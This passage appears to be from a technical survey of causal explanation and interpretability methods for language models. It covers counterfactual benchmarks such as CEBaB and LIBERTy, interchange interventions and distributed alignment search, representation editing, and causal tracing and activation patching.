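The programs that produced counterfactual texts for testing CausaLM could delete adjectives or swap names, but they couldn't turn a complaint about the food into praise without changing the rest of the review. Abraham and colleagues therefore paid people to make such edits, and used the resulting dataset, CEBaB, to test CausaLM and several other methods on the same reviews.

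### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

CEBaB began as 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited the reviews with one goal per edit, such as making the service good or removing any opinion of the noise, and had to leave everything else unchanged. The edits expanded the dataset to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged whether each text was positive, negative or silent about each aspect of the restaurant, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority judgement of the edited aspect matched the goal.

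Two versions of a review that differ in only one aspect form an edit pair. Comparing their star ratings shows how much that aspect affects human readers, and comparing a classifier's predictions for them shows how much it affects the classifier. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star ratings, using only one version of each review so that it could not learn the effects by comparing versions.

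| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the four aspects as people do, but it gives service and ambiance roughly 40% too much weight.

### The effect for one review

These are averages, and someone who asks why a classifier gave a particular review four stars wants the effect for that review. If N(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for the original and N(x′) the list for the edited version, the individual causal concept effect is

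N(x′) − N(x)

The following example uses invented probabilities for the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and for an edited version in which the food is terrible. The last row is an invented estimate from an explanation method that is given only the original review.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
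| food: negative | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| effect | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| estimate | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

A method's error is the average distance between the effect and its estimate over all edit pairs. Abraham and colleagues measure distance in three ways. The straight-line (L2) distance is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.20 in this example. The cosine distance, which compares only directions, is 0.02. The norm difference, which compares only lengths, is 0.17, because the effect has length 0.62 and the estimate has length 0.45. So the estimate has almost the right direction but is too small.

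### Another review with the same labels

As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues used a method that requires no assumptions about how the classifier works. It looks for another original review that already has the labels the edited review should have. For the lobster review, it needs one with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise, perhaps "Gorgeous room, but cold pasta and a surly host". The method runs the classifier on this review and subtracts the output for the unedited lobster review. A separate model predicts the labels.

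These are the errors for BERT as a five-star classifier, where lower is better:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | subtracts two random lists of probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| sampled review | uses another review with the right labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | predicts the output from the aspect labels, then changes one label | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
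| conditional expectation | compares average outputs for the two values | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| nullspace projection | deletes the concept from the vectors | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | trains a second classifier without the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | measures sensitivity along a direction for the concept | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | divides the credit for a prediction among concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

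Only S-Learner and nullspace projection match or beat the sampled review on any of the three measures. CausaLM does worse on all three, and its estimates of an effect's size are no better than random ones.

If a method always predicted no effect, its L2 distance and norm difference would be equal, because both would be the average length of the true effects. TCAV's two scores are nearly equal although its directions are no better than random, which suggests that its estimates are close to zero and that the average true effect has a length of about 0.8. The L2 distances of the sampled review, nullspace projection and CausaLM are all close to that length, so these methods are about as far from the truth as a prediction of no effect. The sampled review estimates the size of effects better than any other method here, but it differs from the original review in its wording and the dishes it mentions,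 which adds noise to every estimate.

CausaLM did much better in its own tests, but those compared averages over whole datasets, where overestimates for some texts can cancel out underestimates for others. CEBaB also includes edits that change a concept instead of removing it. CausaLM gives the same estimate for a review with good food whether the edit makes the food bad or leaves it out, but the first change lowers BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average and the second by 0.82. Nullspace projection has the same limitation, yet it estimates the direction of effects about as well as the sampled review does. Abraham and colleagues suspect that its advantage over CausaLM comes from using the original classifier instead of training a new one.

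### Learning from the edits

None of these methods learned from edited reviews. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues train a copy of the classifier that does learn from them. For an unedited review, the copy must give the same output as the original classifier. In the simpler of two versions, they also add a new token to the end of the unedited review to stand for a change, such as "food: negative". The copy must then give the output that the original classifier gives for the edited review. After training, the copy needs only the lobster review and the token to predict what the classifier would do if the review had called the lobster terrible.

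CEBaB supplied 19,684 training pairs with human edits. As a cheaper alternative, Wu and colleagues paired reviews with other reviews that had the right labels, which gave 74,574 pairs.

| Method, explaining BERT | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner with human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| proxy with sampled reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
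| proxy with human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

S-Learner hardly improved when given the same edits as extra data, so the gain seems to come from training the copy directly on the classifier's counterfactual outputs. The copies also predict star ratings about as well as the classifiers they explain, and Wu and colleagues suggest deploying them instead.

A proxy trained on human edits may partly learn how CEBaB's workers edit, because the same workers could contribute to both the training and the test set. It also has to be retrained for each classifier. Wu and colleagues avoided this retraining by showing GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, some example edits and asking it to edit the review. When the classifier was GPT-2, the errors were 0.43, 0.40 and 0.24, close to those of the proxies.

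### Generated and matched reviews

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. Their prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed, which they identified from a causal graph. It does not hold mediators fixed (concepts that the changed concept influences), because that would remove part of the effect. They tested all 24 possible changes in CEBaB (six for each of the four aspects) on five classifiers, two of them language models with billions of parameters. The generated counterfactuals gave the best explanations.

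Generating a new text for every question is slow and expensive, so they also improved on the sampled review. Their alternative, matching, searches a fixed collection for the text most similar to the original among those with the desired concept value. This is up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text. They use ChatGPT only during training, to write counterfactuals. The matcher learns to give a review a vector close to those of its correct counterfactuals and valid matches, and far from those of counterfactuals that changed the wrong thing. It beat every other matching method they tried, including Abraham and colleagues' sampled review.

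Averaging over several matches or several generated texts improved every method, probably because a single sampled review introduces noise. If the matches are independent and right on average, averaging four of them halves the typical error.

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations called order-faithfulness, which requires a method to rank one change above another only if the first has a larger true effect. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, and that any method that ignores causal structure fails it in at least one case. The first half of the proof shows that the expected prediction for an approximate counterfactual equals the prediction under the real intervention. A language model's rewrite may lack this property, for example if it also changes a confounder, so the theorem does not guarantee that any particular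 rewriter will produce order-faithful explanations.

### Counterfactuals from a known process

In *LIBERTy* (January 2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues replace the human editors with a structural causal model they wrote themselves. The model's equations produce concept values, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a persona (some facts about the writer) and a template (an outline, taken from a real text in two of the three datasets). To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it while keeping all the recorded noise the same, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

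GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always chooses the most probable token. Unlike the Gumbel method, this leaves no sampling noise to carry over to the counterfactual text. Without other variation, texts with the same concept values would be identical, so the persona and template provide that variation and count as part of the noise.

One of their examples is an interview with an African-American male nurse who works in psychiatry. For such a nurse, the equation for the department reduces to

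D = round(0.5 G + 0.4 + ε)

where G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and D is 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. Suppose that ε = 0.7. With G = 1, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2. With G = 0 and the same ε, it is 1.1, which rounds to 1. The counterfactual nurse is therefore a woman who works in intensive care, and the interview describes a different job. An editor asked to change only the nurse's gender would have left her in psychiatry.

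| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | applicant's personal statement | one of three grades | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words. In the medical posts, the disease causes the symptoms, whereas in the interviews the nurse's circumstances affect the risk of violence.

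Toker and colleagues report the mean of CEBaB's three distances and turn order-faithfulness into a score. For two changes to the same text, they check whether the estimated effects on each class are in the same order as the true ones. If changing a nurse's gender raises the probability of "verbal violence" by 0.30 and changing her age raises it by 0.10, estimates of 0.12 and 0.05 are too small but in the right order. Random estimates would get about half of these comparisons right.

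### Matching comes first

LIBERTy tests the methods on five classifiers. Three are smaller models trained on the generated texts, and the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, received only instructions. LEACE, the linear erasure method, needs a value that means "absent", which symptoms have but gender does not, so LIBERTy applies it only to the medical posts, and there only to the three trained classifiers. The right half of the table gives the other methods' averages over the same cases.

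| Method | Error, all cases | Order, all cases | Error, LEACE's cases | Order, LEACE's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching, fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| matching, model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
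| generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method fine-tunes DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict the same label as the classifier, then compares texts by their representations in the fine-tuned model. Its low errors show that it did not seriously underestimate effects here. Underestimation was a risk because fine-tuning places texts with the same label close together, so the nearest match would tend to get the same prediction as the original. Toker and colleagues think the fine-tuned representations emphasise the differences that matter for the task.

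Some of the advantage comes from the matcher's resemblance to the classifier. The error is 0.16 when the classifier, like the matcher, is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 when it is GPT-4o. For CVs graded by GPT-4o, generated counterfactuals had a lower error than this kind of matching (0.43 against 0.50), although matching put more of the effects in the right order.

The generated counterfactuals came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. Its prompts specified at most which concepts were confounders and which were mediators, so it could only estimate whether a change of gender would move the nurse to another department. Across four prompts tested on the CVs, the error ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59, so better wording would probably not have closed the gap. A newer model might give better estimates, but it could not recover the equations or the noise from a single text.

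### What each reference is worth

In both benchmarks, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two texts can be computed exactly, but the second text may not be the correct counterfactual for the first.

The second text in each CEBaB pair is a worker's guess at what the reviewer would have written. In 176 cases, two edits had the same original and the same goal, and most of these pairs differed by no more than one star in their final rating. A one-star difference is small compared with the average effect of food (1.84 stars) but large compared with that of noise (0.72 stars). Workers were also told to keep the other aspects fixed, although a diner who hated the food might have judged the service more harshly too.

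LIBERTy's second text is exact by construction, but only for an invented process, so LIBERTy calls its references "silver". The process includes whatever else GPT-4o changes when it regenerates the text. In the nurse's interview, the original speaker is called James, but the counterfactual speaker is called only "Nurse", and the opening answer is worded differently. A classifier's reaction to these changes counts as part of the effect of gender. GPT-4o may also fail to express the concept. Human readers could identify 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs.

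Toker and colleagues argue that using human edits as the reference favors methods that imitate human editors, which would explain why generated counterfactuals beat matching on CEBaB and lose to it on LIBERTy. But LIBERTy, their own benchmark, favors matching, because the texts available for matching come from the same equations and the same writer as the references. The two benchmarks also address different questions. A company that wants to know how its classifier's output changes when a CV states a different gender needs a minimal edit. If it wants to know how the classifier would treat a woman whose gender had also affected her career, the mediators need to change too, which requires a causal model the company believes.

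### Changing the text or changing the vectors

Most of the successful methods in these tests run the unaltered classifier on a complete second text, supplied by a person, a language model or a search. Even the best matcher on LIBERTy uses internal representations only to choose that text and does not change the classifier's vectors. Using the same classifier for both texts avoids CausaLM's problem of comparing two classifiers, and the second text can give a concept a new value instead of only removing it.

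The results are evidence against erasure more than against intervening on representations in general. In the second version of their proxy, Wu and colleagues replace part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from another review that has the desired value, instead of adding a token. Trained on human edits, this version reached errors of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.27 for BERT, almost the same as the version with the token. A representation can therefore support accurate estimates if training forces it to store each concept in a known place, but that training depended on counterfactual texts or on matched reviews used in their place.

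Erasure may still help rank concepts by their overall effect. Toker and colleagues ranked symptoms by their average effect over the whole dataset. For the three trained classifiers, LEACE put 62% of symptom pairs in the right order, compared with 43% for generated counterfactuals and 86% for matching with the fine-tuned model. LEACE's lead over generated counterfactuals is weak evidence because it comes from only seven symptoms in one synthetic dataset, but it suggests that a method that explains single predictions poorly can still help identify which concepts matter overall.

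## Swapping internal variables: interchange interventions and composed meaning

An editor can reverse a restaurant review's opinion of the food by changing a few words. Some of what a language model has to work out is harder to change this way because it is a relation between parts of the text. Suppose a prompt asks a model to answer "yes" if a price is between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars and "no" otherwise, and then gives the price as 3.50. To answer, the model might first determine whether the price is above the lower limit. No word in the prompt expresses this. It depends on both 3.50 and 1.30, so changing it by editing the text also changes the price or the range.

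Who did what to whom is also a relation. "Cats chase dogs" and "Dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, and no single word determines which animals do the chasing.

If a model computes such an intermediate quantity, its hidden state must contain the result at some point, and a researcher could change it there. An interchange intervention does this by copying part of the hidden state from a run on one text into a run on another.

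### Copying from one run into another

The method starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves the task, written as a small causal model. For the price task, let A be true if the price is above the lower limit, and B if it is below the upper limit. The answer is "yes" if both are true. The test has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a source text and record the part of its hidden state that supposedly holds A.
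2. Run it on a base text and, at the same layer, overwrite that part with the recorded numbers. The later layers then compute an answer from the altered state.
3. Do the same in the causal model, giving A its value from the source and keeping everything else from the base.
4. Compare the two answers.

The prompt above is the base, and its answer is "yes". In the source, the range is 3.00 to 7.00 and the price is 2.00, so A is false. With A copied from the source, the causal model answers "no". The language model should also switch to "no", although no digit in its prompt has changed. If the copied numbers held the source's price or its range instead, the answer would stay "yes", because the source's price of 2.00 lies within the base's range of 1.30 to 8.55, and the base's price of 3.50 lies within the source's range.

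Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two answers match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. The small model is then a causal abstraction of the network. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the small model's variables gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening.

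The source text supplies the variable's new value, so nobody has to know in advance which numbers in the hidden state represent "above the limit".

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" only if both are 1, like the last step of the price task. It computes two hidden numbers,

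h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | no |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | no |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |

All four answers are right. Suppose we guess that h₁ stores the first condition and h₂ the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first condition should make both conditions true. But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "no".

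There are 16 pairs of base and source, and only this one fails when we copy h₁, so the accuracy is 15/16, or 94%. This score has to be compared with a baseline, because a network that always answered "no" would match the causal model in 12 of the 16 cases.

The guess fails because the network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes both conditions into each hidden number. If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives hidden numbers of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "yes". All 16 swaps succeed in the rotated coordinates, so the first condition is stored along a direction in the hidden space rather than in a single neuron.

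### Searching for the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduce in the same paper, learns it from the swaps themselves. If h_b and h_s are the hidden vectors for the base and the source, the altered vector is

h′ = R⁻¹ [ (I − D) R h_b + D R h_s ]

Here R is a rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate that belongs to the variable and 0s elsewhere. The formula rotates both vectors, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back.

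Let y* be the causal model's answer after the corresponding swap. DAS chooses R to minimise

−Σ log p(y* | base text, h′)

over many pairs of base and source. The network's weights stay frozen, and only the rotation changes. Because rotations vary continuously, the loss has a gradient, whereas a search over word edits or groups of neurons has to try one candidate after another.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on BERT with a task in which negation reverses the answer. BERT must decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "The people are not playing instruments", although a sitar is an instrument. The causal model has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence implies its replacement, and another for whether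 the sentences contain a negation. Copying the negation variable from the sitar example into the taxi example should change the answer without adding "not" to either sentence.

At the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, the best rotation used 256 of the 768 coordinates for each variable and made all such swaps succeed. The nearest alignment that used whole neurons scored 51%. Each accuracy is the best of three attempts, measured on the same pairs DAS used to learn the rotation.

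A perfect score also doesn't establish exactly what BERT had computed. With a second rotation, Geiger and colleagues could split the part that seemed to hold the relation between the two words into one part for each word, with 97–98% accuracy. BERT may therefore have stored "taxi" and "car" side by side and compared them only in later layers. In another experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. The same attempt to split the relation failed in that network, with 51% accuracy where chance is 50%. The network had evidently computed whether the objects in a pair were equal and no longer needed their identities.

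### Prices in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the price task using Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Its hidden vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. Ordinary DAS also requires researchers to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. The new version, Boundless DAS, learns this during training by giving every coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually pushing it toward 0 or 1.

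They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The last column of the table gives the approximate accuracy with a random rotation.

| What the model supposedly computes on the way | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| that, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| the midpoint of the range, then the price's distance from it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
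| the range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca answers only 85% of the prompts correctly, while the causal models make no mistakes, so Alpaca's errors limit the scores. The two causal models with comparisons reach that level, and the other two stay well below it. Each score is the best over several layers, token positions and training runs, which biases all four upward.

The results also show that the outcome of the comparison is available around the tenth of 32 layers, shortly after the price tokens, and that Alpaca later copies it to the last token before the answer. Each variable takes up only 5–10% of the coordinates.

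To check that the rotation had not just fitted particular prompts, Wu and colleagues learned it with the range 5.49 to 8.49 and then applied it unchanged to the range 2.51 to 5.51. The accuracy was 0.94 for the first range and 0.95 for the second. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". With the True/False answers, the rotation stopped working only near the output, where the model presumably turns the result into a particular word.

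On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, swaps of the two comparisons still had the predicted effect up to 71% of the time. This suggests that Alpaca handles these prompts in much the same way as those it answers correctly, and narrowly misses the right answer.

### Training a network to obey a causal model

DAS looks for a causal model inside a network without changing the network's weights. Interchange intervention training, the method of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), changes the weights so that the network implements a chosen causal model. The developer decides in advance which part of the hidden state should hold each variable, and training adjusts the weights until swapping those parts has the effects the causal model predicts.

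The tiny network already answers all four inputs correctly, so ordinary training does little to make it separate the two conditions. If we require h₁ to hold the first condition and h₂ the second, the failed swap from (1, 1) into (0, 1) produces a loss, which training can reduce by turning the weights back towards zero degrees. The swap succeeds once the angle is below about 10 degrees.

The method could make a model more robust because swaps create combinations that the training texts lack. A thousand texts give a million ordered pairs of base and source. Suppose that no negated sentence in the training data involves taxis and cars. A swap can still combine the taxi example with the negation from the sitar example, and the causal model supplies the correct answer. Training would then penalise a network that had learned to treat taxis as a sign of "implies". The method resembles counterfactually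 augmented data in this respect, but it changes hidden states instead of texts.

If the loss on swaps falls to zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) states this guarantee and uses the method to predict glucose in patients with type 1 diabetes. It adds that the results can depend on which parts of the network the developer assigns to which variables. The software library *pyvene* (2024) shows how to apply the training to a hidden layer of the language model GPT-2.

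The guarantee covers only the swaps included in the loss, so a low loss on the training pairs doesn't ensure that swaps between new texts will work. The network also inherits any mistakes in the causal model. If a causal model of restaurant reviews ignored irony, training would teach the network to ignore it too. And someone has to write a program that computes the right answer after every swap, which is easy for two price comparisons but hard for the star rating of a review.

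### Replacing a word inside an encoding

Networks would need less training for new combinations if they already stored words separately from their positions. In August 2026, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reported evidence that they do.

The study starts from what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same sum. The network must somehow attach each word to its position. The study's hypothesis is that it multiplies them. Every word has a vector f and every position a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of a number from f with a number from r. The representation of the whole text is

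E = W (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where the matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

Because the whole is a sum, one can replace a word by subtracting its term and adding another. In a simple example from the study, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and a pair of letters has two coordinates, one for each position. CA is then (3, 1). To get CB, we subtract (0, 1), which stands for A in second position, and add (0, 2):

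(3, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, 2) = (3, 2)

Now suppose that W turns every vector (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). CA becomes (4, 2), and the same edit gives

(4, 2) − (1, −1) + (2, −2) = (5, 1)

This is the transformed version of CB. Both numbers changed although only one letter did, so nobody could have found the second letter by looking at individual coordinates.

The researchers fitted the vectors f and r, along with W and b, to make E match the network's own hidden states, then used the fitted terms to edit those states. In one set of experiments, they edited the vector that a language model computes for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, which they assumed summarises the preceding words. When they edited this vector to replace one noun, a separate decoder usually produced the altered list or sentence from it. For all seven language models, the decoder was almost as reliable on edited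 vectors as on unedited ones.

But because the researchers had trained this decoder themselves, its success shows that the vector contains the structure, not that the language model uses it. They therefore ran a second set of experiments on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which the model itself produced the answer. The tasks included arithmetic, logic, computer code and changes to English sentences. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. For example, −2 + 3 × −4 is −14, but when the researchers replaced 3 with 8 inside the representation, the model usually answered −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time.

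They could also move a word without changing it. GPT-OSS had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. After an edit that moved "polite" from the object to the subject, it described the economists as polite. Such edits worked for 98.0% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses and 89.2% of prepositional phrases.

Editing the vectors at a word's own position was generally enough to replace the word. To move a word, the researchers also had to edit the vectors of other tokens, and success fell substantially when they didn't. So GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly in one place but spreads information about its role across the sentence. An intervention on a single vector may therefore change which animal the sentence mentions without changing which one does the chasing.

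### Known words in new positions

The formula would also fit if the network stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula without certain combinations of word and position, then tested it on those combinations. If the items were unrelated, the formula could match the leftover words to the leftover positions only by chance. With three missing combinations, it would be right one time in 3! = 6. It did far better than that for nearly all the networks and tasks, although not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

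This result concerns the representations of texts that the network can already process, so it doesn't show that the network will handle new combinations correctly. The study cites earlier work by Kim and Linzen (2020), in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may learn orderly representations only for the combinations it has encountered. If so, interchange intervention training would still be useful.

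### A map that can fit anything

DAS uses rotations, which can only recombine the coordinates linearly. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test becomes worthless. Any causal model that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as four further assumptions hold:

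- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the causal model's variables.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why. If every input has its own hidden state, that state identifies the input. A flexible enough map can then convert the state into the values the causal model would compute for that input and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the map has to turn the coordinates back into a hidden state, and it can produce one that leads to the required answer, so the map rather than the network has carried out the causal model's computation.

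Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using invertible neural networks in place of rotations. In one task, about who gave what to whom, the next word after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should be "Juana". The causal model has a variable for the order in which the two names recur. The researchers tested small Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

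Earlier findings about where a network stores a variable also disappeared with the more flexible maps. In the experiment on pairs of equal objects, rotations had worked in the first layer but failed in the third, which suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer accessible in the third layer. With the flexible maps, the swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

### How much the objection covers

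The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, like the new price ranges for Alpaca, but it is incomplete because the flexible maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

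The DAS papers had already included some checks on random networks. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could not raise accuracy on small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because such a large space contains many accidental structures to exploit. Wu and colleagues tried a randomly initialised network with Alpaca's architecture. The best rotation reached 69% accuracy, barely above the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. Its accuracy fell to 0% on every test of new prompts, while Alpaca's results did not collapse.

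Restricting the maps to rotations removes much of the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. There is growing evidence that they store some concepts in other ways, which a rotation would miss. More flexible maps could find these concepts, but there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose during training along with the model's own ability, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them towards the linear view, but they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task. A linear swap can also mislead by creating a state that the model would never produce or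 by activating a dormant subspace, as *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

The objection applies less to the edits to GPT-OSS, because the researchers fitted their formula only to reproduce the model's hidden states, not to make edits succeed. The edits could therefore have failed to produce the predicted effects. The formula also cannot fit everything. When the researchers applied it to small networks that copy or reorder letters, a scheme with 729 possible positions fitted worse than one with 21. The formula's weakness is that someone has to specify the positions in advance, which the researchers could do because they had generated every sentence from a known grammar.

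## Whether an altered internal state corresponds to any text

An unaltered hidden state always corresponds to the text the model has just processed. Once a researcher overwrites part of that state, there may be no text that would have produced the altered state. The model still computes an answer from it, often a sensible one, so the problem is easy to miss.

### Noise on a name, or another name

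In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to investigate where a language model stores its facts. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record every hidden state. In the noisy run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one hidden state to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried the information.

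Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 factual statements that it completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state around layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. At that token, restoring a run of ten MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention parts recovered 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

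Meng and colleagues' noise is much larger than the noise used to certify classifiers against synonyms. Its standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings, so a noised token lies roughly √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as far from the average embedding as a typical real token. Noise of one standard deviation changed the answers too little to be useful. They also tried noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, which had smaller but still measurable effects.

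One can also hide the subject by replacing its name with another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this approach with adding noise on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared with a replaced name. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced name.

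The disagreement doesn't prove that noise is at fault, because the two methods remove different information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden. The replacement preserves the information that the person is a political leader, so it can't reveal a part of the model that recognises political leaders in general. Noise removes that information too, but the paper warns that results with noise depend heavily on the noise level.

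Zhang and Nanda looked for damage inside GPT-2 Small using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model normally completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer), called name movers, that copy a name to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer became "John", and the heads' attention shifted to that name. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names.

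An even split could also occur on ordinary text. If the sentence continued "Carol gave a book to", both John and Mary would be reasonable answers and attention might be split in the same way, so a third name would have been a useful control. The restored runs are stronger evidence of a malfunction. Another group of heads steers the name movers away from the wrong name. Restoring these heads recovered all of the right name's lead after a replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49), so the noise had disturbed something else as well. One head in the first layer, which helps on real prompts by detecting the repeated name, seemed to do harm under noise.

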